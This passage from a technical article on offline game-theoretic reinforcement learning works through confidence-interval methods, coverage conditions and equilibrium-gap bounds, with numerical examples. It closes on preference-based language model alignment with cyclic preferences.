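\mathcal E(f,\pi)={}&\frac1n\sum\left(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\right)^2\\
&-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum\left(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\right)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

With plenty of records, a prediction of 0.5 now scores 0. A prediction of 0.7 scores $0.29-0.25=0.04$, the square of its Bellman error.

The method relies on two assumptions about the class, for every policy $\pi$ that the learner evaluates:

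$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Realizability:}\quad & Q^\pi\in\mathcal F,\\
\text{Completeness:}\quad & \mathcal T^\pi f\in\mathcal F\ \text{ for every } f\in\mathcal F.
\end{aligned}
$$

Realizability means that the true value function is in $\mathcal F$. Completeness means that some $f'$ in $\mathcal F$ can match the average of the targets exactly. Without completeness, the subtracted minimum can be too large, so a badly wrong function can score close to zero. Enlarging $\mathcal F$ helps with realizability but may break completeness, because $\mathcal T^\pi f$ must also be in $\mathcal F$ for every added function $f$. Both assumptions may hold approximately, with mean squared errors of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ for realizability and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$ for completeness. In a game, each player $i$ has its own rewards and therefore needs its own class $\mathcal F_i$.

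The learner keeps all functions whose score is at most

$$\beta=\frac{80\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}|/\delta)}{n}+30\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},$$

where $\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}$ is the set of all policies it evaluates, including deviations. The lowest and highest values that the remaining functions give for $\pi$ at the starting state are the bounds $L(\pi)$ and $U(\pi)$. If realizability holds exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every true value lies between its bounds. If it holds only approximately, the learner has to know roughly how large $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is in order to set the threshold.

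The 2022 algorithms subtract a margin from the value function at every state, and the lowered function may fall outside the function class. Xie and colleagues apply pessimism only at the starting state, and every function they keep nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. In linear problems with few actions, their method needs less data than that of Jin and colleagues by a factor of about $d$, the number of features.

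### How coverage determines the width

The width $\Delta(\pi)=U(\pi)-L(\pi)$ depends on how well Bellman errors on the data predict Bellman errors in the situations that $\pi$ reaches. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions under $\pi$, with later steps discounted. Adding up the Bellman errors along a play makes the intermediate values cancel, which gives

$$f(s_0,\pi)-V^\pi(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\left[f-\mathcal T^\pi f\right].$$

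The remaining functions have small errors under the data distribution $d_D$. To carry this over to $d^\pi$, the proof uses the coefficient

$$\mathscr C(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\left[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\right]}{\mathbb E_{d_D}\left[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\right]}.$$

The new coefficient is never larger than the ordinary coverage coefficient, and it may be much smaller. In the missing-payoff game, the pair $(a_2,b_1)$ never occurs in the data, so the ordinary coefficient is infinite. If the learner knows that each payoff is the sum of a row number and a column number, the new coefficient is 9, because the errors on the three recorded pairs determine the error on the fourth.

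If both assumptions hold exactly, the width is at most about

$$34\,\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathscr C(\pi)\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the 34 comes from adding up the constants in the proof. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is informative only once $n$ exceeds about 115,000 times $\mathscr C(\pi)$ times the logarithm. The formula is therefore useful for showing how the width shrinks, but not for choosing the size of a dataset.

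The full version of the bound also applies to policies that the data only partly cover. If $\pi$ spends 1% of its time in situations the data never include, the coefficient can be infinite. The bound can treat that 1% separately, which adds at most $0.19\,V_{\max}$ when $\gamma=0.9$, and apply the coefficient only to the rest.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

BCEL can look for a Nash, a correlated or a coarse correlated equilibrium. These differ in whether players may coordinate and in how a player may deviate. Let $D_i(\pi)$ be the set of joint policies that can result when player $i$ deviates from $\pi$ and the others don't. The gap is the largest gain available to any player:

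$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\pi^\dagger\in D_i(\pi)}\left[V_i(\pi^\dagger)-V_i(\pi)\right].$$

Earlier definitions added up the gains of all the players. In a two-player zero-sum game, this sum is the duality gap, which is between one and two times the larger of the two players' gains.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose their actions independently, and player $i$ may replace its whole policy with any other in its class. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players may coordinate through a shared random signal. The possible deviations are the same as for Nash, so a player has to decide before seeing the signal whether to ignore it. In a correlated equilibrium, a player sees its recommended action and may then switch to another, according to any rule $\phi_i(s,a_i)$.

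A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other produces a correlated equilibrium. Neither driver gains by disobeying, but their actions are not independent, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors receive a signal to make the same randomly chosen move, so they always draw. A player who ignores the signal and always plays rock still gets 0 on average, so the coarse correlated gap is 0. The correlated gap is 1, because a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock and can win 1 by playing paper.

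Correlated equilibria involve many more deviations. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a player has $A^S$ deterministic policies but $A^{AS}$ rules for changing a recommendation. The width depends on the logarithm of the number of deviations, which is $A$ times larger.

### Choosing the smallest estimated gap

BCEL has four steps:

1. For each player $i$ and each policy in $\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}$, it keeps the functions in $\mathcal F_i$ with a score of at most $\beta$.
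2. It takes their lowest and highest values at the starting state as $L_i(\pi)$ and $U_i(\pi)$.
3. For each candidate $\pi$, it computes the estimated gap

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)=\max_i\left[\max_{\pi^\dagger\in D_i(\pi)}U_i(\pi^\dagger)-L_i(\pi)\right].$$

4. It outputs the candidate $\hat\pi$ with the smallest estimate.

A single agent can choose a policy by maximising a lower bound on its value, because the agent's loss is the best policy's value minus the chosen policy's value, and the best policy's value is the same whichever candidate it chooses. In a game, the best value player $i$ could get depends on what the others do, so it changes from candidate to candidate. The learner therefore also needs an upper bound on this best value, since an underestimate could make the learner miss a profitable deviation. It still uses a lower bound for the candidate's own value. With one player,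 the first term in the estimated gap is the same for every candidate, so BCEL reduces to the method of Xie and colleagues.

In the missing-payoff game with plentiful data, BCEL outputs $a_1$ and $b_2$, like the earlier pessimistic methods. Its estimated gap of 0.25 equals the true gap, because each player could gain exactly 0.25 by deviating, whatever the missing payoff is.

### The bound for any number of players

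The main theorem of Zhang, Bai and Jiang holds for all three kinds of equilibrium. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every candidate $\pi$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le{}&\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)+\frac{4\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}\\
&+\max_i\min_{\tilde\pi_i\in D_i(\pi)}\left[\Delta_i(\tilde\pi_i)+\Delta_i(\pi)+\mathrm{subopt}_i^\pi(\tilde\pi_i)\right],
\end{aligned}
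$$

where

$$\mathrm{subopt}_i^\pi(\tilde\pi_i)=\max_{\pi^\dagger\in D_i(\pi)}U_i(\pi^\dagger)-U_i(\tilde\pi_i).$$

Here $\pi$ is the comparator policy, and its gap is zero if it is an equilibrium. The second term accounts for a function class that contains the true value functions only approximately. $\Delta_i(\pi)$ is the uncertainty about the comparator's value to player $i$. $\tilde\pi_i$ is an alternative deviation by player $i$, chosen to make the bound small, and $\Delta_i(\tilde\pi_i)$ is small if the data cover $\tilde\pi_i$ well.

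The last term, the suboptimality correction, is the highest upper bound of any deviation minus the upper bound of this alternative. It is zero for the optimistic best response, which is the deviation with the highest upper bound. If the data cover that deviation poorly, a better-covered alternative may give a smaller total despite its correction. Huang and colleagues later used a chi-squared version of this trade-off for language models.

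To see where the terms come from, take $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0$. Since every estimated gap is at least the true one and $\hat\pi$ has the smallest estimate, $\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)$. For each player $i$ and any alternative $\tilde\pi_i$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi^\dagger\in D_i(\pi)}U_i(\pi^\dagger)-L_i(\pi)
&=U_i(\tilde\pi_i)+\mathrm{subopt}_i^\pi(\tilde\pi_i)-L_i(\pi)\\
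&\le V_i(\tilde\pi_i)-V_i(\pi)+\Delta_i(\tilde\pi_i)+\Delta_i(\pi)+\mathrm{subopt}_i^\pi(\tilde\pi_i).
\end{aligned}
$$

The difference $V_i(\tilde\pi_i)-V_i(\pi)$ is at most $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)$, since $\tilde\pi_i$ is one of the deviations. This proves the theorem.

The minimum has a simpler form. Written out, the alternative's width plus its correction is

$$\Delta_i(\tilde\pi_i)+\mathrm{subopt}_i^\pi(\tilde\pi_i)=\max_{\pi^\dagger\in D_i(\pi)}U_i(\pi^\dagger)-L_i(\tilde\pi_i),$$

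because $U_i(\tilde\pi_i)$ cancels. The best alternative is therefore the deviation with the highest lower bound. The value of player $i$'s true best response must lie between the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound. So, apart from the approximation term, the bound adds to the comparator's gap the uncertainty about its value and the uncertainty about what a best response to it would earn.

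For a single agent, this bound is looser than necessary. The uncertainty about the best response is the same for all candidate policies, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the extra loss is at most $\Delta(\pi)$, as in the bandit.

The argument requires only valid intervals, so it would also apply to the estimated gap that Cui and Du minimised in 2022. BCEL's algorithm is new mainly in how it builds the intervals, and the adaptive bound comes from a sharper analysis of much the same selection rule.

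### A short proof for two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' strategies can be chosen separately. Let $U(\mu,\nu)$ and $L(\mu,\nu)$ be bounds on the max player's expected payoff $V(\mu,\nu)$. Each player optimises its own worst case:

$$\hat\mu=\arg\max_\mu\min_{\nu'}L(\mu,\nu'),\qquad \hat\nu=\arg\min_\nu\max_{\mu'}U(\mu',\nu).$$

This is the rule that Cui and Du used for games with countable states. Zhang, Bai and Jiang observe that it is a minor variant of BCEL, because the same pair minimises the estimated duality gap

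$$J(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}U(\mu',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}L(\mu,\nu').$$

Let $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ be an equilibrium in the policy class, and let $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ be any alternative strategies. Define

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\mu)&=\max_{\mu'}U(\mu',\nu^*)-U(\tilde\mu,\nu^*),\\
\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\nu)&=L(\mu^*,\tilde\nu)-\min_{\nu'}L(\mu^*,\nu').
\end{aligned}
$$

Whenever the intervals are valid, the duality gap of the output is at most $J(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$, which is at most $J(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ because the output minimises $J$. Then

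$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\mu^*,\nu^*)={}&U(\tilde\mu,\nu^*)+\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\mu)-L(\mu^*,\tilde\nu)+\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\nu)\\
\le{}&V^*+\Delta(\tilde\mu,\nu^*)+\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\mu)\\
&-V^*+\Delta(\mu^*,\tilde\nu)+\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\nu).
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality uses the definition of equilibrium. No $\tilde\mu$ earns more than the value of the game $V^*$ against $\nu^*$, so the upper bound on its payoff is at most $V^*$ plus the width. Likewise, no $\tilde\nu$ holds $\mu^*$ below $V^*$, so the lower bound is at least $V^*$ minus the width. The two copies of $V^*$ cancel, and since $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ were arbitrary,

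$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\le\min_{\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu}\big[&\Delta(\tilde\mu,\nu^*)+\Delta(\mu^*,\tilde\nu)\\
&+\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\mu)+\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\nu)\big],
\end{aligned}
$$

where the gap is now the duality gap.

The data still have to cover the equilibrium, even though the interval width there, $\Delta(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, no longer appears in the formula. Keeping to $\mu^*$ or $\nu^*$ counts as a possible deviation, so a wide interval at the equilibrium makes the corrections large. The definitions imply that the right-hand side is at least $\Delta(\mu^*,\nu^*)$.

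### Ruling out bad deviations

Unilateral coverage is a special case of these conditions. Take an equilibrium as the comparator, and suppose $\mathscr C$ is at most $C$ for every policy in which one player deviates from it. Whichever deviation turns out to be the optimistic best response, its width is then small and its correction is zero. Under exact realizability and completeness, the gap is at most of order

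$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

(The paper's definition of $C$ measures Bellman errors under the equilibrium policy, but the proof needs them under the deviating policy.)

The theorem itself requires less, because the data need to cover only the comparator and each player's optimistic best response. Zhang, Bai and Jiang illustrate the difference with a matrix game. Each cell below gives the payoff to the max player, who chooses the row, and the share of the data that comes from that pair of actions.

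| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5 ($p_1$) | 0.75 ($p_2$) | 0.75 ($p_2$) |
| $a_2$ | 0.25 ($p_2$) | 0 ($p_3$) | 0 ($p_3$) |
| $a_3$ | 0.25 ($p_2$) | 0 ($p_3$) | 0 ($p_3$) |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$. (The paper swaps the players' roles in its description, but the pair is an equilibrium only if the row player maximises.) Suppose recorded payoffs are noisy, $p_1$ is 0.5 and $p_2$ is 0.001, so that deviations from equilibrium are rare in the data. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires $1/(p_2\varepsilon^2)$ records for a gap of $\varepsilon$, or 10 million records when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

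But each deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25, so the learner can rule it out without a precise estimate. About $1/p_2$ records, or 1,000, are enough to push the upper bound for every deviation below the upper bound for keeping to the equilibrium. The optimistic best response is then the equilibrium action, which makes up half the data. The requirement falls by a factor of 500, to the larger of $1/p_2$ and $1/(p_1\varepsilon^2)$, which is 20,000 records.

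Covering the optimistic best response is enough, but the intervals determine which deviation that is. A deviation missing from the data usually has the highest upper bound because nothing rules out the maximum reward. Data on equilibrium play alone are therefore still insufficient, as the 2022 theorem requires. The adaptive bound reduces the precision needed, because the data must contain enough about each bad deviation to rule it out, but not necessarily enough to measure its value accurately.

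The improvement also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, every action earns 0 against the equilibrium strategy, so no amount of data can rule any of them out. The worst-covered action then determines the bound, as it does under unilateral coverage.

### Every comparator at once

As in the bandit, the bound holds for every comparator at once, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is best. The comparator doesn't have to be an equilibrium. In the missing-payoff game, using the equilibrium as the comparator gives a bound of 0.75, however many records there are of the other pairs, because the data lack one player's deviation from it. The pair $(a_1,b_2)$ has a gap of 0.25, but the data include both deviations from it, so using it as the comparator gives a bound that approaches 0.25 as the widths shrink. BCEL's output has the same gap of 0.25.

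Such a comparator also helps when the policy class contains no equilibrium. The bound then includes the gap of the best available candidate, plus the uncertainty about that candidate and about the best responses to it.

### Learning state values instead of action values

An action-value function takes the joint action as input, which brings back exponential dependence on the number of players. Zhang, Bai and Jiang therefore give a second version of BCEL that learns a state-value function $g_i(s)$, with one entry per state instead of one for every joint action in each state.

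The joint actions in the data were drawn from the data source's policy, but the learner needs the average under $\pi$. The second version corrects for this with importance weighting, multiplying each record's squared error by $\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)/d_A(\mathbf a\mid s)$, where $d_A(\mathbf a\mid s)$ is the probability that the data source chose $\mathbf a$ given $s$. The rest of the algorithm and the form of the bound stay the same.

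The learner has to know $d_A$, but records of human players don't include it. If $\pi$ takes a joint action that the data source never takes, the weight is undefined, and the learner has to treat the value of $\pi$ as completely unknown.

The largest weight, $C_A(\pi)$, also multiplies the amount of data required. The second version removes the exponential term from the size of the function class, but this weight can still grow exponentially with the number of players, as can Cui and Du's coverage coefficient.

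The bound multiplies separate coefficients for state coverage and action coverage, which makes it looser than a bound with one joint coefficient. Suppose a policy visits one state ten times as often as the data source does but chooses actions there at the same rates. In another state, which both visit equally often, the policy takes one action ten times as often. The joint coefficient is 10, while the product of the separate coefficients is 100. After converting between the two ways of limiting the length of play, the new bound is smaller than the 2022 bound for many players by a factor of $\sqrt S$ and larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

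### Computation and restricted deviations

BCEL establishes how much data is enough, but it is impractical to run because it computes an interval for every policy and compares every candidate with all its deviations. With 20 states and four actions, one player has about a trillion deterministic policies. BCEL has no counterpart to the more practical single-agent algorithm that Xie and colleagues also developed. That algorithm improves a policy gradually instead of searching through all policies, and its guarantee is slightly weaker.

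Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria when the payoffs are known. Zhang, Bai and Jiang left open whether an efficient offline algorithm exists for them, even with few states. The quasi-polynomial-time algorithm of Nika and colleagues partly resolves this for coarse correlated equilibria. In each state it runs Optimistic Hedge, in which players repeatedly shift probability towards actions that have done well. Its guarantee assumes unilateral coverage, so it lacks BCEL's adaptive property.

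The other main limitation is that BCEL measures gaps within a policy class. If the class for rock-paper-scissors contains only "always rock" for each player, the gap is zero because neither player has another policy to switch to, even though an opponent from outside the class could win every round by playing paper. Zhang, Bai and Jiang handle this with an assumption they call strategy completeness, which requires the best deviation in the class to come within $\varepsilon_\Pi$ of the best deviation overall. The true gap is then at most $\varepsilon_\Pi$ larger than the gap within the class. A richer policy class makes $\varepsilon_\Pi$ smaller, but it also increases $\log|\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}|$ and requires realizability and completeness to hold for more policies.

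## How the suboptimality correction behaves

In the 2023 bound, the sum of an alternative deviation's interval width and its suboptimality correction is smallest for the deviation with the highest lower bound. Zhang, Bai and Jiang do not state this, but it follows directly from their definitions. They describe the choice of alternative as a trade-off between how close it is to a best response and how well the data cover it. For the optimistic best response, the sum equals the interval width, so the smallest sum never exceeds that width.

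### The correction is not the true loss

The correction compares upper confidence bounds, so it can differ from what the player would actually lose by choosing the alternative. Let $\ell(\tilde\pi)$ be this true loss, the value of the best deviation minus the value of $\tilde\pi$, and let $\pi^o$ be the optimistic best response. If the intervals are valid,

$$\ell(\tilde\pi)-\Delta(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{subopt}(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\ell(\tilde\pi)+\Delta(\pi^o).$$

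With little data, the correction can be large for the best deviation and zero for a bad one. The total is more reliable because it is never less than the true loss.

More data can also increase the correction. If new records lower one alternative's upper bound and contain nothing about the others, that alternative's correction grows by the same amount. The total can't grow as long as the intervals are nested (each new interval lies inside the previous one), because the highest upper bound then never rises and the alternative's lower bound never falls.

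Ordinary confidence intervals are not always nested. For example, if the margin is $\sqrt{2/N}$ for $N$ records and an action wins 30 of its first 50 trials and 60 of the next 150, its interval moves from 0.40–0.80 to 0.35–0.55. Its lower bound falls by 0.05, and the total can rise by as much. A learner can prevent this by keeping only the overlap, 0.40–0.55, but both intervals must then be valid at once, which requires slightly wider margins for the same overall risk of error.

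### Before and after the learner rules out the deviations

In the three-by-three game from the previous section, the equilibrium $(a_1,b_1)$ has a payoff of 0.5 and makes up half the data. Each of the four unilateral deviations leaves the deviating player 0.25 worse off and makes up 0.1% of the data. The remaining 49.6% of the data covers pairs that neither player can reach from the equilibrium by deviating alone, so it doesn't affect the bound.

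Suppose recorded payoffs are either 0 or 1 and the intervals are Hoeffding intervals with $\log(2/\delta)=4$. The margin for a pair with $N$ records is then $\sqrt{2/N}$, and each interval fails with probability at most 3.7%. The table shows the max player's part of the bound when every average equals the true mean and every count equals its expected value. The alternative is to keep playing $a_1$.

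| Records in total | Records of each deviation | Width for $a_1$ | Correction for $a_1$ | Total | Width at the optimistic best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 640,000 | 640 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

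With ten records, all the intervals run from 0 to 1 and the correction is zero, so a zero correction does not indicate good coverage. The correction then grows because the data narrow the interval for $a_1$ but contain almost no information about the deviations, whose upper bounds stay at 1. It peaks at about 0.47, although the true loss from keeping to $a_1$ is zero. After about 3,600 records, the upper bounds of $a_2$ and $a_3$ start to fall, and so does the correction.

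At about 29,000 records, the upper bounds of $a_2$ and $a_3$ drop below that of $a_1$. Keeping to $a_1$ is then the optimistic best response, so the correction is zero. Only the uncertainty about the equilibrium payoff remains in the bound, and from here on, quadrupling the dataset halves the bound.

The correction for $a_2$ is zero while $a_2$ has the highest upper bound, then grows towards the true loss of 0.25. Meanwhile, the total for $a_2$ falls from 1 towards 0.25.

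The figure of 29,000 assumes accurate averages. If a deviation's average is too high by the full margin, its upper bound is two margins above its true value. To be sure of ruling it out, the learner needs two margins to be at most 0.25, which takes 128 records of each deviation, or about 128,000 records in total. Because counts also vary, the learner needs about 160,000 records for a 98% chance that all four deviations appear at least 128 times.

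The min player's part of the bound is the same size, so the bound on the duality gap reaches 0.01 at 640,000 records. With the same intervals, a bound that requires precise estimates of all the deviations would need 320 million records to reach 0.01. This is 500 times as many, the same ratio as in the earlier comparison of 10 million with 20,000, which left out constants. But 20,000 records would not be enough in practice, since the max player's part of the bound alone is still 0.08 at that size.

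### The price of a bad deviation

How many records a deviation requires depends on how bad it is. Suppose the learner knows the equilibrium payoff almost exactly, and a deviation would cost the deviating player $g$. In the worst case its upper bound is two margins above its true value, so it exceeds the equilibrium payoff by at most two margins minus $g$. To keep this excess below $\varepsilon$, the deviation needs about

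$$N=\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{(g+\varepsilon)^2}$$

records. The table applies this formula to a target duality gap of 0.01, which allows 0.005 per player.

| Loss from deviating ($g$) | Records of the deviation | Total records if it makes up 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 123,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,600 | 2.6 million |
| 0.01 | 36,000 | 36 million |
| 0 | 320,000 | 320 million |

The adaptive bound therefore helps most when bad deviations are very bad. When $g$ is zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, it brings no improvement.

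The dependence on $1/g^2$ is not just a result of using Hoeffding intervals. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, study a learner that can choose which pair of actions to sample next and wants to identify a deterministic equilibrium exactly. An earlier lower bound, which they cite, shows that such a learner needs at least on the order of

$$\log(1/\delta)\sum_{\text{deviations}}\frac{1}{g^2}$$

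samples, and their own algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this. As in the 2023 bound, only the equilibrium's row and column matter. In the three-by-three game the sum is $4\times16=64$. An offline learner can't direct its sampling, so it must wait until the rarest deviation has appeared often enough.

If the equilibrium is mixed, every action that a player uses with positive probability earns the same payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so $g$ is zero for all of these actions. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) nevertheless proves that some games need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and others need as few as $1/\varepsilon$. An individual game can therefore be easier than the worst case for reasons other than the correction.

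### Why a single agent needs no data on bad actions

Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that a single agent doesn't have to rule out bad actions at all. Let $g_{\min}$ be the smallest loss from taking a wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards, and let $P$ be the lowest probability with which the data source produces any state and action that the optimal policy uses. A pessimistic learner then finds an exactly optimal policy from about

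$$\frac{H^3}{P\,g_{\min}^2}$$

recorded sequences, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps. This number doesn't depend on a target error. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of $H^2$.

If the optimal policy visits some states very rarely, $P$ may be tiny and the result of little use. With only the usual coverage coefficient, the number of sequences grows as $1/(\varepsilon g_{\min})$, which is still better than $1/\varepsilon^2$. This dependence on $\varepsilon$ provably can't be improved, because the data may contain almost nothing about a state that the optimal policy reaches with probability around $\varepsilon$.

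In both results the learner compares lower bounds. A bad action's lower bound can't exceed its true value, so the learner chooses the best action once that action's lower bound exceeds the others' true values. In a bandit whose actions have the payoffs in the first column of the three-by-three game (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25), the learner is certain to choose the best action if it has 128 records, even if the other two have none. When the best action makes up half the data, this requires about 256 records in total.

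In the game, the learner must also choose a strategy for the min player, which depends on upper bounds for what the max player could gain. These bounds make every unrecorded action by the max player look like a threat, whereas a pessimistic single agent would never find an unrecorded action attractive. The game therefore requires 128 records of each bad deviation, or about 128,000 records in total.

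### The theoretical bound and the gap estimated from data

By the time the learner can be sure of ruling out all four deviations, it outputs exactly $(a_1,b_1)$. Moving any probability from $b_1$ to another column would raise the upper bound on what $a_1$ can earn, and moving any from $a_1$ to another row would lower the max player's guaranteed payoff. The true gap is therefore zero at 128,000 records. The theoretical bound is still 0.022 because the learner remains uncertain about the value of the game.

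The learner can also compute the estimated duality gap $J$ from its own intervals. For the output $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ and an equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, the proof uses the chain

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\le J(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\le J(\mu^*,\nu^*)\le B,$$

where $B$ is the theoretical bound with the equilibrium as comparator. Each inequality can be loose, and the two examples lose accuracy in different places.

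| Game and data | True gap of the output | Estimated gap of the output | Estimated gap of the equilibrium | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three game, 128,000 records | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Missing-payoff game, unlimited records of the other pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the three-by-three game, the theoretical bound is twice the estimated gap. The difference between the last two quantities in the chain is

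$$B-J(\mu^*,\nu^*)=\min_\nu U(\mu^*,\nu)-\max_\mu L(\mu,\nu^*).$$

Here the correction equals the width of the interval for the equilibrium payoff. The estimated gap includes that width once, while the theoretical bound includes it once for each player.

In the missing-payoff game from 2022, the two-player bound loses accuracy because it fixes the comparator at an equilibrium. The algorithm instead finds $(a_1,b_2)$, whose estimated gap of 0.5 is correct whether the missing payoff is 0 or 1. The general theorem allows that pair as the comparator, which removes the discrepancy.

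The theoretical bound also depends on the unknown equilibrium, so a practitioner can't calculate it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) raises the same objection to unilateral coverage and calls it the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) uses logs of multi-agent play to choose how complex a model of the players' interactions should be. Its guarantee also covers only the candidate it returns, not the accuracy of every payoff.

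The estimated gap is only as reliable as its intervals. If the function class doesn't contain the true value functions, the intervals may miss the true values and the estimate may be too low. The theoretical bound needs the same assumptions, but it can show in advance which kinds of data would help.

### Deviations that never appear

The theoretical bound for the missing-payoff game stays at 0.75 because the learner never gets past the first phase. Suppose the missing payoff is 0, so the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ and the data lack the max player's deviation to $a_2$. As an alternative, $a_2$ has a width of 1 and a correction of 0, which total 1. For $a_1$, the width shrinks to zero, but the correction grows to 0.75 because the upper bound for $a_1$ falls to 0.25 while the upper bound for $a_2$ stays at 1. More records of the other pairs can't reduce this correction. If the missing payoff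 is 1, the same happens on the min player's side.

More generally, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has no information about one of the max player's deviations. The highest upper bound is then 1, and no lower bound can exceed the value of the game $V^*$, so the max player's part of the bound is at least $1-V^*$. If the missing deviation is the min player's, that player's part is at least $V^*$. If both players have a missing deviation, the two parts add up to at least 1, the largest possible gap.

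A missing deviation is harmless only if the player couldn't gain from it, whatever its payoff might be, or the learner can infer its payoff from other records. The first condition holds, for example, when the max player already gets 1 at equilibrium, and the second holds in the additive version of the missing-payoff game.

Nika and colleagues still describe unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for any meaningful guarantee. They cite Zhang, Bai and Jiang, who call it unavoidable only in the worst case. Zhang, Bai and Jiang's bound allows each deviation to appear less often in the data, but each must still appear, apart from the exceptions above.

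The number of records needed can be small. In the missing-payoff game, a learner that knows payoffs are deterministic can find the equilibrium after one record of the missing pair. A learner that doesn't know this and uses the margin $\sqrt{2/N}$ needs 32 records.

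## 2024: aligning language models when preferences form a game

Developers often align a language model using a fixed set of comparisons. The model before alignment, called the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, writes two responses to a prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The theory treats a whole response as one action, so the problem has a single step however long the response is.

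The Bradley–Terry model applies here with a player's total reward replaced by a score $r(x,a)$ for each response $a$ to a prompt $x$. The goal is then to find a policy with a high average score. A general preference model uses no scores, only the probability $P(a\succ b\mid x)$ that people prefer $a$ to $b$, with $P(a\succ b\mid x)+P(b\succ a\mid x)=1$.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose 35% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 20% in the order B, C, A, and 45% in the order C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The table gives the probability that a random person prefers the row to the column.

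| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

No set of scores can reproduce these numbers. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A the highest score because A wins the most comparisons overall. It predicts that people prefer A to C about 52% of the time, but the true figure is 35%. A model trained to maximise this score would always answer A, even though 65% of people prefer C to A.

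The alternative target is the minimax winner, the policy whose worst-case probability of being preferred to another policy is highest. Here it answers A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time. To write this as a zero-sum game, let $\ell(a,b)=2P(a\succ b)-1$, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a tie. Two policies play against each other, and the payoff $\ell(\pi,\pi')$ is the average of $\ell$ over their responses. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is zero and the minimax winner is an equilibrium strategy for both. If both use $\pi$, the duality gap is

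$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=2\max_{\pi'}\ell(\pi',\pi).$$

For "always A" the best rival is "always C", with a payoff of 0.3, so the gap is 0.6.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give disagreement between groups of people as one reason to drop scores. They also trained two models on the same comparisons, a reward model that scores each response separately and a preference model that takes both responses and predicts which is preferred. With the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 as the base, the preference model was correct on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8%. In three other categories, they were within two percentage points of each other. These results support using preference models, but they are not evidence of cycles, since comparing two responses may be easier than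 scoring each one alone.

### Over-optimisation

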